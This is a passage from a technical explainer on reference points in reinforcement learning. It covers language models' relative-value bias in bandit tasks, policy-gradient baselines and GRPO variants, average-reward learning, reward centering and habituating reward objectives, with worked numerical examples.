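Both values run from 0 to 1. The absolute value places a payoff within the range of all payoffs the model has encountered so far, and the relative value places it within the range of the current round. The model uses only the absolute value when ω = 0, so the partner has no effect, and only the relative value when ω = 1.

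If we ignore random variation, payoffs in the eight-machine task run from $15 to $36. The absolute value of $18 is then 3/21, or 0.14, and that of $21 is 6/21, or 0.29. Their relative values are 1 and 0, because the $18 machine paid more than its partner and the $21 machine paid less. With the average weight on relative value for the plain list, 0.109, the combined values are 0.24 for the $18 machine and 0.25 for the $21 machine, so the better machine is slightly ahead. With the average weight for explicit comparisons, 0.257, they are 0.36 and 0.21, so the worse machine has the higher value. The two machines have equal value at a weight of one eighth.

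The $18 machine would beat the $33 machine only if the weight on relative value were above 0.4. Three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine when the prompt contained comparisons, so they must have weighted relative value much more heavily in this task than the average suggests.

In one task, where every payoff was 0 or 1, models of purely absolute value fitted better than the formula. Hayes and colleagues point out that a different bias could produce the same choices in that task. The language models seemed to give more weight to results that confirmed their current preference than to results that contradicted it, which favours whichever option is already ahead in its pair.

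GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in the transfer test, .847, and the strongest relative value bias overall. Its mistakes were presumably rarer but more systematic than those of the weaker models. In a version of the task with only two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine once in 57 runs.

Most of these models had been trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation, often using human ratings, so the raters might have passed on a human bias. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, which had only learned to predict text. It chose past winners 61% of the time with the plain list and 91% with comparisons. They also looked at 3,072 units in the model's final hidden layer, which it uses to choose the next word. The share of units whose activity tracked the difference in relative value between the two machines rose from 3% with the plain list to 72% with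 comparisons, while the share that tracked the difference in absolute value fell from 19% to 2%. Training on text prediction alone can therefore produce the bias, although Gemma may have picked it up from the many comparisons that people write down.

These models are now several generations old, and published repeats of the transfer test on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, if any exist. Researchers still give bandit tasks to language models, but to study other questions. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) examines how the meanings of words bias a model's exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) looks at models that stick too firmly to one option. It uses only one pair of options, so it can't test how models choose between options learned in different pairs.

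Newer models may do better. Hayes and colleagues told the models to answer without explaining their choice. In the first study, they also asked for an estimate of each machine's payoff before the choice, and the bias disappeared. Both models then chose almost perfectly, which people given the same instruction had not done. A model that reasons before it answers might well make such an estimate without being asked, but this guess still needs testing.

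Even a strong bias in this test would not be value drift, because the experiments did not change the models' weights. The bias arose within a single prompt and ended with it. The models had all the information they needed to earn more, and asking them to use it was enough to correct their choices. The experiments do not show whether a model trained on its own biased choices would come to favour past winners permanently.

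Stored memory could make the bias last longer even if the model's weights are fixed. An assistant might save a note that one supplier was better than another without recording their prices. If a third supplier came along months later, asking the assistant to estimate the costs would not help much, because it would no longer have those prices.

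## Why a baseline in the learning rule leaves the objective unchanged

In the choice experiments, people and language models compared each option with its partner and later gave up money because of these comparisons. A learning rule can also compare every reward with a reference point, even a moving one, without changing what the agent pursues. Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy to make actions followed by high rewards more likely, can do this. Developers train language models with these methods, and the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, have used them to retrain a model on its users' responses.

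### Why the baseline cancels out

Suppose the coffee robot now picks a corridor at random, going left 80% of the time and right 20%. It stores one number, its preference for left, and a higher number makes left more likely. After each trip it changes the number by

step size × (reward − baseline) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with the preference. Under the usual (logistic) formula for turning a preference into a probability, it is 0.2 after a trip to the left and −0.8 after a trip to the right. The robot goes right less often, but each trip to the right moves the preference further, so the baseline's average contribution is baseline × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.

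The same happens with any number of actions. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, π′(a) for the rate at which that probability changes, and b for the baseline. The sensitivity is π′(a)/π(a), and averaging over actions multiplies it by π(a) again:

sum of π(a) × b × π′(a)/π(a) = b × sum of π′(a) = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to one, so raising the probability of some actions lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for language models, where an action is the choice of the next piece of text. The baseline can depend on the situation and on everything that has happened so far, but not on the action the agent is about to take.

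In this example, a trip to the left earns a reward of 6, a trip to the right earns a reward of 4, and the step size is 1. The table shows how the preference for left changes under four baselines.

| Baseline | After going left (80%) | After going right (20%) | Average change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.20 | −3.20 | +0.32 | 3.10 |
| 3.2 | +0.56 | −0.64 | +0.32 | 0.23 |
| 5.6 | +0.08 | +1.28 | +0.32 | 0.23 |
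| 100 | −18.80 | +76.80 | +0.32 | 1,462 |

The robot's average reward is 5.6, and using it as the baseline cuts the variance of the updates by more than 90%. A baseline of 100 is far too high and makes the updates very noisy, but it still doesn't change the average update.

In the maze described earlier, adding 2 to every reward taught the agent never to leave. A baseline can't do this. At each step the rule subtracts it from the total reward that follows, and each subtraction cancels on average, however long the route. (Reward centering changes the rewards themselves, so it needs a task without an end.)

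### Running averages and value estimates

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) credits Ronald Williams's 1992 paper with a simple baseline, the average of all rewards so far. This average rises as the agent improves, so a reward of 7 that once strengthened an action may later weaken it. That looks a lot like Ben or Ana getting used to a salary, but the proof applies to each update separately, so the baseline can move by any amount between updates without changing the objective.

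A more precise baseline is an estimate of the current situation's value. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much more reward an action leads to than the policy earns on average from the same situation. For the robot, the advantage is 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 for going left and 4 − 5.6 = −1.6 for going right. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training language models on human ratings, trains a second network to estimate these values.

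A value estimate is guaranteed to leave the objective unchanged only when the rule subtracts it as a baseline. Many methods also use the estimate in place of rewards that have not yet arrived, and then a wrong estimate biases the update. Ahmadian and colleagues varied how heavily PPO relied on this substitution while training models based on Llama-7B. The models earned less reward as PPO relied on it more, and the version without this substitution did best.

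An agent may not need to know how good any situation is in absolute terms. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) trained a network to predict only the difference in value between two situations. This leaves an unknown offset in every advantage, but the offset doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels on average. A large offset still adds noise, which they reduced by ranking the starting situations against each other. Their agent performed about as well as standard PPO on 49 Atari games.

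### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Training a value network for a large language model takes a lot of compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it for its R1 model in early 2025, does not use one. The model answers the same prompt several times, a checker marks each answer 1 or 0, and the learning rule subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark.

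Strictly, this breaks the condition, because each answer's own mark is part of its baseline. Such a dependence can stop learning entirely. If the robot subtracts 6 whenever it goes left and 4 whenever it goes right, the difference between reward and baseline is always zero and the robot learns nothing, although going left still gives more reward. The rule could use this baseline only by adding back the average effect of the subtraction, 0.8 × 6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which here would be the entire update.

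The group average distorts the update far less. If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so GRPO gives each right answer 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any further scaling. A leave-one-out method satisfies the condition because it compares each answer only with the other seven, and it gives about 0.857 and −0.286. GRPO's values are exactly seven eighths of the leave-one-out values.

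Including an answer in its own group average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in two lines in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If every group has the same size, the factor is the same for every prompt, and a slightly larger step size compensates for it.

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every mark equals the average, so the group produces no update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that this biases the average in the groups that remain. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Any group that does contain one has an average of at least 0.125, so a right answer's mark is at most 0.875 above the average, whereas it would be 0.95 above an accurate baseline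 of 0.05.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which averages over all groups, including those that produce no update. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is accurate when all groups are included. They also gave hard problems more weight, and scores rose on five mathematics benchmarks. Subtracting the group average already gives the right update direction on average, so the gain probably comes from the added weight on hard problems. Trainers can also change the weighting by accident. When all of a prompt's answers receive the same reward, sampling new answers until the rewards differ gives that prompt more weight, whereas switching to a randomly chosen prompt increases all updates by the same factor.

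### Dividing by the spread

GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the marks in the group, and this does change the objective. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the scores; if four are right, it is 0.5 and the division doubles them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. They removed the division and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

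Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model maximises. If p is the chance of a right answer to a prompt, subtracting the baseline alone raises the average of p over all prompts. In large groups, also dividing by the standard deviation raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead.

Suppose a small model has room for only one improvement. It could go from 50% to 60% on one problem, or from 5% to 11% on another. The first would add more correct answers, with a gain of ten percentage points rather than six. But the second would raise GRPO's objective more, because 2 arcsin √p increases by 0.23 for the second and 0.20 for the first. If the model could learn to solve every problem, the two objectives would agree, because both are highest when every p is 1. Davis and Recht see no reason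 to prefer the arcsine to p itself.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect from how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems. With large groups, the division would raise the share of training devoted to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in many groups at these extremes the answers were all right or all wrong.

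After 150 steps of that simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems had reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO, so the bias may be useful. But the standard deviation of such marks is at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and part of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps. The simulation also gave each problem its own separate parameter, so learning one problem never made performance on another worse.

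Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer after its reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the model wrote much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about equally well. This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each answer's update by the answer's length, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers.

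Neither division makes the objective drift as the model succeeds more often. The arcsine objective differs from the one the designer probably had in mind, but it remains the same function of the success rates throughout training.

### Same average, same variance, different result

In the robot's table, baselines of 3.2 and 5.6 give the same average change and the same variance, but they change the effect of a single trip. The reward of 4 for going right counts as a loss against a baseline of 5.6, which makes the robot more likely to go left, but as a gain against 3.2, which makes it more likely to go right again. With the lower baseline, a few unlucky trips in a row could leave the robot rarely trying the left corridor, with little chance to discover its mistake.

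In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour. They tested it with three actions that had fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. At every step they calculated the baseline with the lowest variance, then added or subtracted one half to get two baselines with equal variance.

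With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. Some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the lowest-variance baseline, settled on the action that paid 0.7. Chung and colleagues prove that, for a problem like this one, training with the lowest-variance baseline has a positive chance of settling on the wrong action permanently, while training with another baseline that has more variance always reaches the right one.

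A simpler test had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as a gain. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the action with reward 0. In a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, an agent with a low baseline settled on a policy that never reached any goal in time. Agents with high baselines received more reward, but they kept wavering and didn't fully settle on the best route either.

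*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that a baseline helps natural policy gradient by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing variance, as is usually assumed. Earlier work had found that without a baseline, the method can fail even when all rewards are positive and free of noise, because every action the agent tries becomes more likely. The paper proves that subtracting the policy's true average reward guarantees that the agent reaches the best policy, even though the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. The proof assumes that the agent knows this average, which a real agent has to estimate.

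These problems are very small, and natural policy gradient is unusually prone to getting stuck. Chung and colleagues prove that an agent using ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better of two actions, although in practice it may stay near the worse one for a long time.

For language models, there is more direct evidence about noise than about committal behaviour. In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied leave-one-out training with a fixed total number of answers per update, so larger groups meant fewer prompts. Group size affects the noise in the update but not its expected value. Yet models did consistently better on mathematics and programming when the trainer adjusted the group size during training than when it stayed fixed.

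An agent that settles on the 0.7 action still has its old objective, so this is not value drift. It has stopped collecting the evidence that would move it to a better action. Chung and colleagues prove that an agent ends up at the best action with any baseline within fixed limits, provided it keeps trying every action often enough and the learning rule corrects for those forced choices. But real training runs end after a limited number of steps, so two agents with the same objective can keep different policies only because they started with different baselines.

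## Average-reward learning and reward centering

Subtracting a baseline inside the learning rule does not change the objective. Average-reward methods instead subtract an estimate of the average reward from the reward itself, even though the average reward is what the agent is supposed to maximise. This works as long as the task never ends, although it looks circular and resembles a hedonic treadmill.

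The average reward of a policy π is its mean reward per step over a very long run:

r(π) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × expected sum of the first n rewards

Early and late rewards count equally. Suppose the coffee robot works a loop of three steps. From A it delivers a cup, earns 3 and arrives at B. It then drives to C and back to A, earning nothing for either step. Its average reward is 1 per step.

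Because the loop never ends, the total reward is infinite from A, B and C alike, so it can't show which is the best place to be. The differential value can, because it is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each. From A, the differences are +2, −1 and −1, repeating, so the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. This total never settles, but its mean is 1, which is A's differential value. B's is −1 and C's is 0. A's is highest because a robot there is about to receive the reward, and B's is lowest because a robot there has just received it and has the whole trip back ahead of it.

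### From Blackwell to differential Q-learning

Ronald Howard studied tasks without discounting in a 1960 book, and David Blackwell did so in a 1962 paper (its opening is reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica). Blackwell found this case "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one, and approached it by letting the discount factor rise towards 1. His best-known result, as stated by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, is that with finitely many situations and actions, a single fixed policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. That policy also has the highest average reward.

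For example, the robot might stand at a junction between two loops. The short loop takes one step and gives a reward of 1. The long loop takes three steps and gives a reward of 6 at the end, an average of 2 per step. At γ = 0.5, repeating the short loop forever is worth 2 and repeating the long loop is worth 1.71, so a discounting robot picks the short loop despite its lower average reward. At γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and 17.9. The robot prefers the long loop whenever γ is above about 0.56.

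Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, argued that discounting was unnecessary and that researchers didn't want it for its own sake. His alternative, R-learning, adapts Q-learning to average reward and did much better than Q-learning in some simple tests. *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, an early survey, reports that R-learning seemed not to converge on some problems. Several researchers preferred R-learning anyway, because average reward was closer to what they wanted to maximise.

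Convergence proofs came later. RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 1998, converges, but its user has to choose a reference, such as the value estimate of one particular action in one particular situation. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) tried all 88 possible references of this kind in a queueing task and found that learning was slow when the chosen situation rarely came up. To choose well, a user would need to know which situations a good policy visits often, which is a large part of the solution.

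Differential Q-learning needs no reference because it keeps a separate estimate of the average reward. It provably reaches the highest possible average reward if the agent can get from any situation to any other, keeps trying every action and reduces its step sizes suitably. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each action in each situation, not agents that use a neural network.

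### Learning the average and the values together

The simplest version of the method evaluates a fixed policy. After each step, the agent makes three calculations:

1. error = reward − average estimate + value estimate of the next situation − old value estimate
2. new value estimate = old value estimate + α × error
3. new average estimate = old average estimate + η × α × error

Here α is the step size, and η is a positive constant that sets how fast the average-reward estimate changes relative to the value estimates. Differential Q-learning makes the same updates but learns a value for each action, and it uses the value of the best available action in the next situation.

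The table follows the robot around its three-step loop once, with α = 0.5, η = 0.2 and all estimates starting at zero.

| Move | Reward | Error | New value estimate | New average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 3 | A: 1.5 | 0.3 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 − 0.3 + 0 − 0 = −0.3 | B: −0.15 | 0.27 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 0.27 + 1.5 − 0 = 1.23 | C: 0.615 | 0.393 |

The average-reward estimate reaches 0.60 after the second lap and 0.73 after the third, and it eventually settles at 1. The value estimates settle at 2.67 for A, 0.67 for B and 1.67 for C. Each is 1.67 higher than the true differential value, but the differences between them are correct. The robot needs only these differences to choose.

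A simpler way to estimate the average is to keep a running average of the rewards, moving the estimate a fraction β of the way towards each new reward. On the robot's third move, a running average would fall, because the reward of 0 is below the average estimate of 0.27. The estimate in the table rises instead, because the robot has returned to a place where it is about to earn a reward.

### Why centering speeds up discounted learning

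Most reinforcement-learning programs still discount. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, showed that such programs also learn faster if they subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward. The reason goes back to Blackwell, who split a discounted value into three parts:

discounted value = r(π)/(1 − γ) + differential value + a small error

The first part is the same in every situation, and the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with the same three-step loop. For A, the numbers are:

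| γ | Discounted value of A | r(π)/(1 − γ) | Differential value | Error | Centred value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

At γ = 0.99 the values of A, B and C are about 101, 99 and 100. An agent whose estimates start at zero has to raise all three to about 100 before it can reliably detect differences of 1 or 2. If a neural network estimates the values, a 2% error is enough to hide those differences. With centering, the agent stores the shared part once, as the average reward, and the value estimates only have to represent the differences.

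This benefit is separate from that of a baseline. An advantage is one value minus another, so the shared 100 cancels. But a network that estimates the values still has to learn the 100 first.

Centering lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action a short-sighted agent prefers. The robot with γ = 0.5 still takes the short loop at the junction. But centering makes a discount factor close to 1 easier to use, and an agent with such a discount factor comes close to maximising average reward.

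### Every policy averages zero

If you subtract a policy's average reward from each of its rewards, the results average zero, however good or bad the policy is. A robot that keeps to the short loop earns 1 per step and one that keeps to the long loop earns 2, but the centred rewards of both average zero. Naik and colleagues prove that centred discounted values also average zero when each situation is weighted by how often the policy visits it.

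So an agent that judged each policy only by that policy's own centred rewards would have no reason to prefer the long loop. Average-reward agents do prefer it because, at any given moment, they compare both loops with the same average. Suppose the robot has been on the short loop and its average estimate is 1. Another short loop is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and a long loop, which takes three steps, is worth 6 − 3 × 1 = 3. The robot switches, and its estimate climbs to 2. The long loop is now worth 6 − 3 × 2 = 0 and the short loop 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot stays on the long loop.

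The robot's centred reward rose for a while and then returned to zero, as the classical treadmill theory predicts for a person after a pay rise. It returned to zero because the average rose to match the new reward. The robot still receives twice as much reward as before and would lose by going back. Rayo and Becker's model of happiness has the same structure.

In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rojas and Lee (2025) explicitly distinguish between the sum of centred rewards, which the algorithm learns from, and the long-run average reward, which is the objective. They wanted agents to learn the whole range of likely outcomes and not just the mean, so they modelled the reward per step instead of the centred sum.

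An engineer monitoring such a robot needs the average estimate or the raw rewards to see which job it has. A log of centred rewards would look the same in the long run for a robot earning 1 per step and a robot earning 2, and it would show only a temporary dip if a robot settled into a worse job.

### The average as the price of time

At the junction, the robot subtracted the average reward once for the short loop and three times for the long one. Each subtraction accounts for the reward the robot could normally have earned in one step, which economists call an opportunity cost. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* gives the general rule that committing to an action that takes time τ has an opportunity cost of τ times the average reward.

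The average reward affects how fast an agent should work as well as which job it should take. Suppose a robot loses 4/τ in reward to energy use on a trip that lasts τ minutes, so faster trips lose more. If the average reward is 1 per minute, the total loss, including the reward forgone during the trip, is 4/τ + τ, which is lowest at two minutes. If the average reward is 4 per minute, the total is 4/τ + 4τ, which is lowest at one minute. The robot wants the same things in both cases, but it moves faster when the average reward is higher.

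In 2007 Niv and colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level of dopamine in the brain, represents the reward an animal forgoes by acting slowly. As *Thorndike's Law 2.0* describes this account, more tonic dopamine means a richer environment and a higher "cost of sloth". According to *Tamping Ramping*, the first models of this kind let the animal choose how quickly to act as well as what to do, and assumed that it maximises average reward.

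*Safety out of control* points out that the brain could quite easily find its average reward by averaging prediction errors, which short bursts of dopamine appear to carry. Over a long stretch, the average prediction error equals the average reward, provided the average hasn't already been subtracted from the errors. The agent adds each situation's value estimate on arrival and subtracts it on leaving, so only the rewards remain. Experiments have confirmed that dopamine influences how vigorously people and animals act for rewards.

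The behavioural evidence is also consistent with this account, though it has other possible explanations. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* found that people wait less time for a reward when money is coming in quickly, as they should if waiting now means forgoing more reward. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, move slowly even when faster movements would earn them more. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* describes them as behaving as though they underestimated how much reward they lose by taking longer, but also discusses models in which movement feels more effortful. The robot example shows why these two explanations are hard to tell apart. If the true average is 4, the robot will take two minutes instead of one either because it estimates the average as 1 or because its energy penalty has risen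 from 4/τ to 16/τ.

A person who gets impatient after moving to a better-paid job may therefore seem to have changed their values, when the only change is that their time is now worth more.

### Experiments on simulated tasks

Naik and colleagues ran their main test on a queue for ten servers. Customers arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a customer earns a reward proportional to the priority but ties up a server for a while. Ordinary Q-learning got worse as γ approached 1, but Q-learning with centering did not, and over a wide range of settings it kept improving up to γ = 1.

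At γ = 0.999, the typical value estimate was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Good policies earn about 2.6 per step in this task, so the part of the values shared by all states should have been around 2,600. The ordinary learner's estimates were apparently still rising towards that level after 80,000 steps.

Naik and colleagues also added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward. This doesn't change how policies rank in a task that never ends, yet ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant. The likely cause is that all estimates start at zero, so actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones when every reward is high, and worse when every reward is negative. With centering, the learning curves were about the same for every constant. The results were similar in three other small tasks, two of which used neural networks.

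Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centering on larger problems, including 15 tasks with simulated robots. They used four standard algorithms and measured how much centering increased each one's lead over random behaviour. The first column of figures below gives their averages, and the other two come from their results for individual tasks.

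| Algorithm | Average gain | Average gain without Swimmer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% | 10% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% | 11% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% | 3% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% | 4% |

Almost all of SAC's average comes from one task, a swimming robot, where its lead grew by 2,273%. In an earlier test, none of the algorithms learned to swim reasonably well in most runs, so even a modest improvement there is a huge percentage of a small lead. The medians give a better idea of what to expect, but they may still slightly overstate the gains. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu report the best setting for each version, and they tried more settings for the centred versions, with five step sizes for the average and three discount factors, against two discount factors for the originals.

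The evidence on constant offsets is much stronger. Adding 100 to every reward made TD3 without centering lose 96% of its lead in a task with a running robot, HalfCheetah, but changed its result by only 4% with centering. High discount factors remained a problem in some of the harder tasks. When γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999, TD3 lost about two thirds of its lead with a four-legged robot that was never reset, even with centering. Naik and colleagues had seen no such decline in their smaller tasks.

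### Estimating the right average

An agent often learns about one policy while following another, which is called off-policy learning. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the value of always taking the best action, although the agent sometimes acts at random. A running average of the rewards measures the average reward of the policy the agent follows, which may differ from that of the policy it is learning about.

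Naik and colleagues show the effect in a row of seven positions, where stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives 1, and both lead back to the middle. They wanted to estimate values for a policy that goes left or right with equal probability, which averages a reward of 0.25 per step. The agent that collected the data went right 70% of the time, so its running average reward settled near 0.5. The error in its value estimates fell quickly as the average rose from zero past 0.25, then rose sharply as the average kept rising, and fell again once the values had adjusted. In general, an average that is wrong by k shifts every centred value by k/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an average that is 0.25 too high makes every value 25 too low.

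The agent can largely avoid this by updating the average from the prediction error, with a correction for how often each policy takes each action. When the average and the values are both correct, the expected corrected error is zero in every position, so the extra time the agent spends on the right no longer matters.

In practice, the plain running average works better than this example suggests. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu found that it helped even in off-policy algorithms, though less than the prediction-error method did. With a walking humanoid robot, the running average increased DDPG's lead by 90%, and the prediction-error method increased it by 103%. These algorithms explore by adding small random changes to the actions they estimate to be best, so the exploring policy and the policy being learned probably earn similar average rewards.

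Convergence proofs have also come closer to covering the methods used in practice. The original proof for evaluating a policy required the step size in each situation to depend on how often the agent had visited it, which programmers don't usually do and can't easily do with a neural network. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning for Average Reward*, removed this requirement when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. For off-policy learning, they prove convergence under any of three extra conditions, one of which is that the average-reward estimate changes slowly enough relative to the value estimates. The conditions seem stricter than necessary. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, one of their formulas gave a maximum speed of zero for the average-reward estimate, but the method converged at a wide range of speeds.

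These proofs assume a separate estimate for each situation, which neural networks do not keep. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares two quantities that are both called prediction error. The explicit error is the target minus the prediction. The implicit error is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when each situation has its own estimate. In a network, one update changes many connected predictions, and the same explicit error can move a prediction by much more or much less than intended.

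The convergence proofs for the average estimate rely on the implicit error, but programs normally use the explicit one. In the Atari game Breakout, Rojas and Lee found that the explicit error could make a differential Q-learning agent's estimate of its average reward diverge. The mistakes build up because each faulty average goes into the next error, which then changes the average. The implicit error made the estimate much more stable. In a test of reward centering on Pong, the explicit error gave stable results, but the implicit error gave higher scores. Each comparison used one game and no more than eight runs, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. The explicit error worked well enough in most of the robot tasks in the 2025 study.

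### When rewards change

In most published tests of reward centering, the rewards stay fixed during a run. Naik and colleagues, for example, added constants to the rewards before training began. If the rewards change during a run, the effect depends on how quickly the estimate of the average reward adjusts.

If every reward rises by 1 at γ = 0.99, every uncentered value has to rise by 100. An agent with centering mainly has to correct one number, the average. Until it does, it behaves somewhat like an agent without centering. The values of situations it visits rise by part of the missing offset while the values of other situations don't change, so familiar choices look better than they should. In a simple discounted learner, this bias fades even if the average is never fully corrected, because the values eventually make up the whole difference.

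Without discounting, an average-reward estimate that lags behind can change decisions directly, because the agent subtracts the wrong amount for each step. Suppose the robot used to have a job that gave a reward of 4 per step. Now it has only the short loop, which gives 1 in one step, and the long loop, which gives 6 over three steps, or 2 per step. The robot knows both rewards, but its average estimate is still 4. The short loop now seems worth 1 − 4 = −3 and the long loop 6 − 3 × 4 = −6, so the robot takes the short loop. It keeps doing so until the estimate falls below 2.5.

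With a running average and β = 0.01, this takes 69 steps. If the robot weights all past rewards equally and had the good job for 10,000 steps, this takes another 10,000 steps. When rewards improve, the robot makes the opposite mistake and spends too long on slow jobs.

The mistake corrects itself because the short loop gives a reward of only 1, which pulls the estimate down until the long loop looks better. The robot was trying to get the highest average reward throughout and only its estimate of that average was wrong, so this isn't value drift. But the same mistake can keep coming back. If spells with a job that gives a reward of 5 alternate with equally long spells without it, and the estimate changes too slowly to follow, it will stay around 3. The robot will then take the short loop in every spell without the job. Someone who watched only those spells might conclude that it prefers quick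 rewards.

Naik and colleagues suggest that centering could also let an agent change its own discount factor as it learns, because centred values hardly depend on γ when γ is close to 1. The agent might lower γ to learn quickly when the world changes, and raise it again once the world is predictable. If a discounting robot at the junction lowered γ below 0.56, it would switch to the short loop even with a perfectly accurate average. If it never raised γ again, it would keep taking the short loop even after getting better information about the two loops.

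## When a moving reference point changes what the agent pursues

Reward centering helps an agent learn, but the objective is still to maximise the raw reward. A designer can instead make the objective the difference between the reward and a reference point, so that the agent pursues gains over what it has got used to. In one important case, this does not change how the agent ranks policies. The ranking can change if the task ends, if losses count more than gains, if the reference point is the agent's own forecast, or if the agent can tamper with the reference point.

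### Getting used to reward in an endless task

Suppose a robot works forever, and its reference point m moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new reward r:

new m = (1 − λ) × m + λ × r

On each step the robot scores r − m, using the m from before the update. It maximises the discounted sum of these scores, and it takes into account that a high reward now will raise m and lower its later scores. Write R for the discounted sum of the ordinary rewards, M for the discounted sum of the reference points, and m₀ for the first reference point. Discounting the update rule and adding it up over all steps gives

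M − m₀ = γ(1 − λ)M + γλR

Solving for M and subtracting it from R gives the robot's total score:

R − M = R × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ) − m₀/(1 − γ + γλ)

The fraction that multiplies R is positive and the same for every policy, and no policy can change m₀, so the policy with the highest R also has the highest total score. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and m₀ = 5, a robot that earns 6 on every step has R = 60, and the formula gives 60 × 0.526 − 26.3 = 5.3. The robot's scores start at 1 and shrink by a tenth each step, and adding them with the discount γ gives the same total.

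As γ approaches 1, the total approaches (average reward − m₀)/λ. Moving from a job with an average reward of 5 to one with an average reward of 6 is then worth a total of 10, spread over the time the robot takes to get used to the new job. The robot still has a reason to take the better job even though its scores fade to zero.

The result requires the robot to keep track of m, and a simple Q-learner doesn't. Suppose the robot can choose between two delivery rounds. One gives a reward of 3 on the way out and 0 on the way back, and the other gives 1 each way. Let m be the last reward (λ = 1) and γ = 0.9. On the first round, the way back scores 0 − 3 = −3, so the round seems worth 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. The second seems worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. (The starting reference point lowers both values by the same amount.) A Q-learner that stores values for places and actions, but not for m, picks the second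 round and gets a total reward of 2 instead of 3. It doesn't account for the next trip's reference point, which starts at 0 after the first round and 1 after the second. Including this difference puts the first round ahead by 0.11. The mistake also disappears if the reference point moves slowly enough, which in this example means λ below about 0.61.

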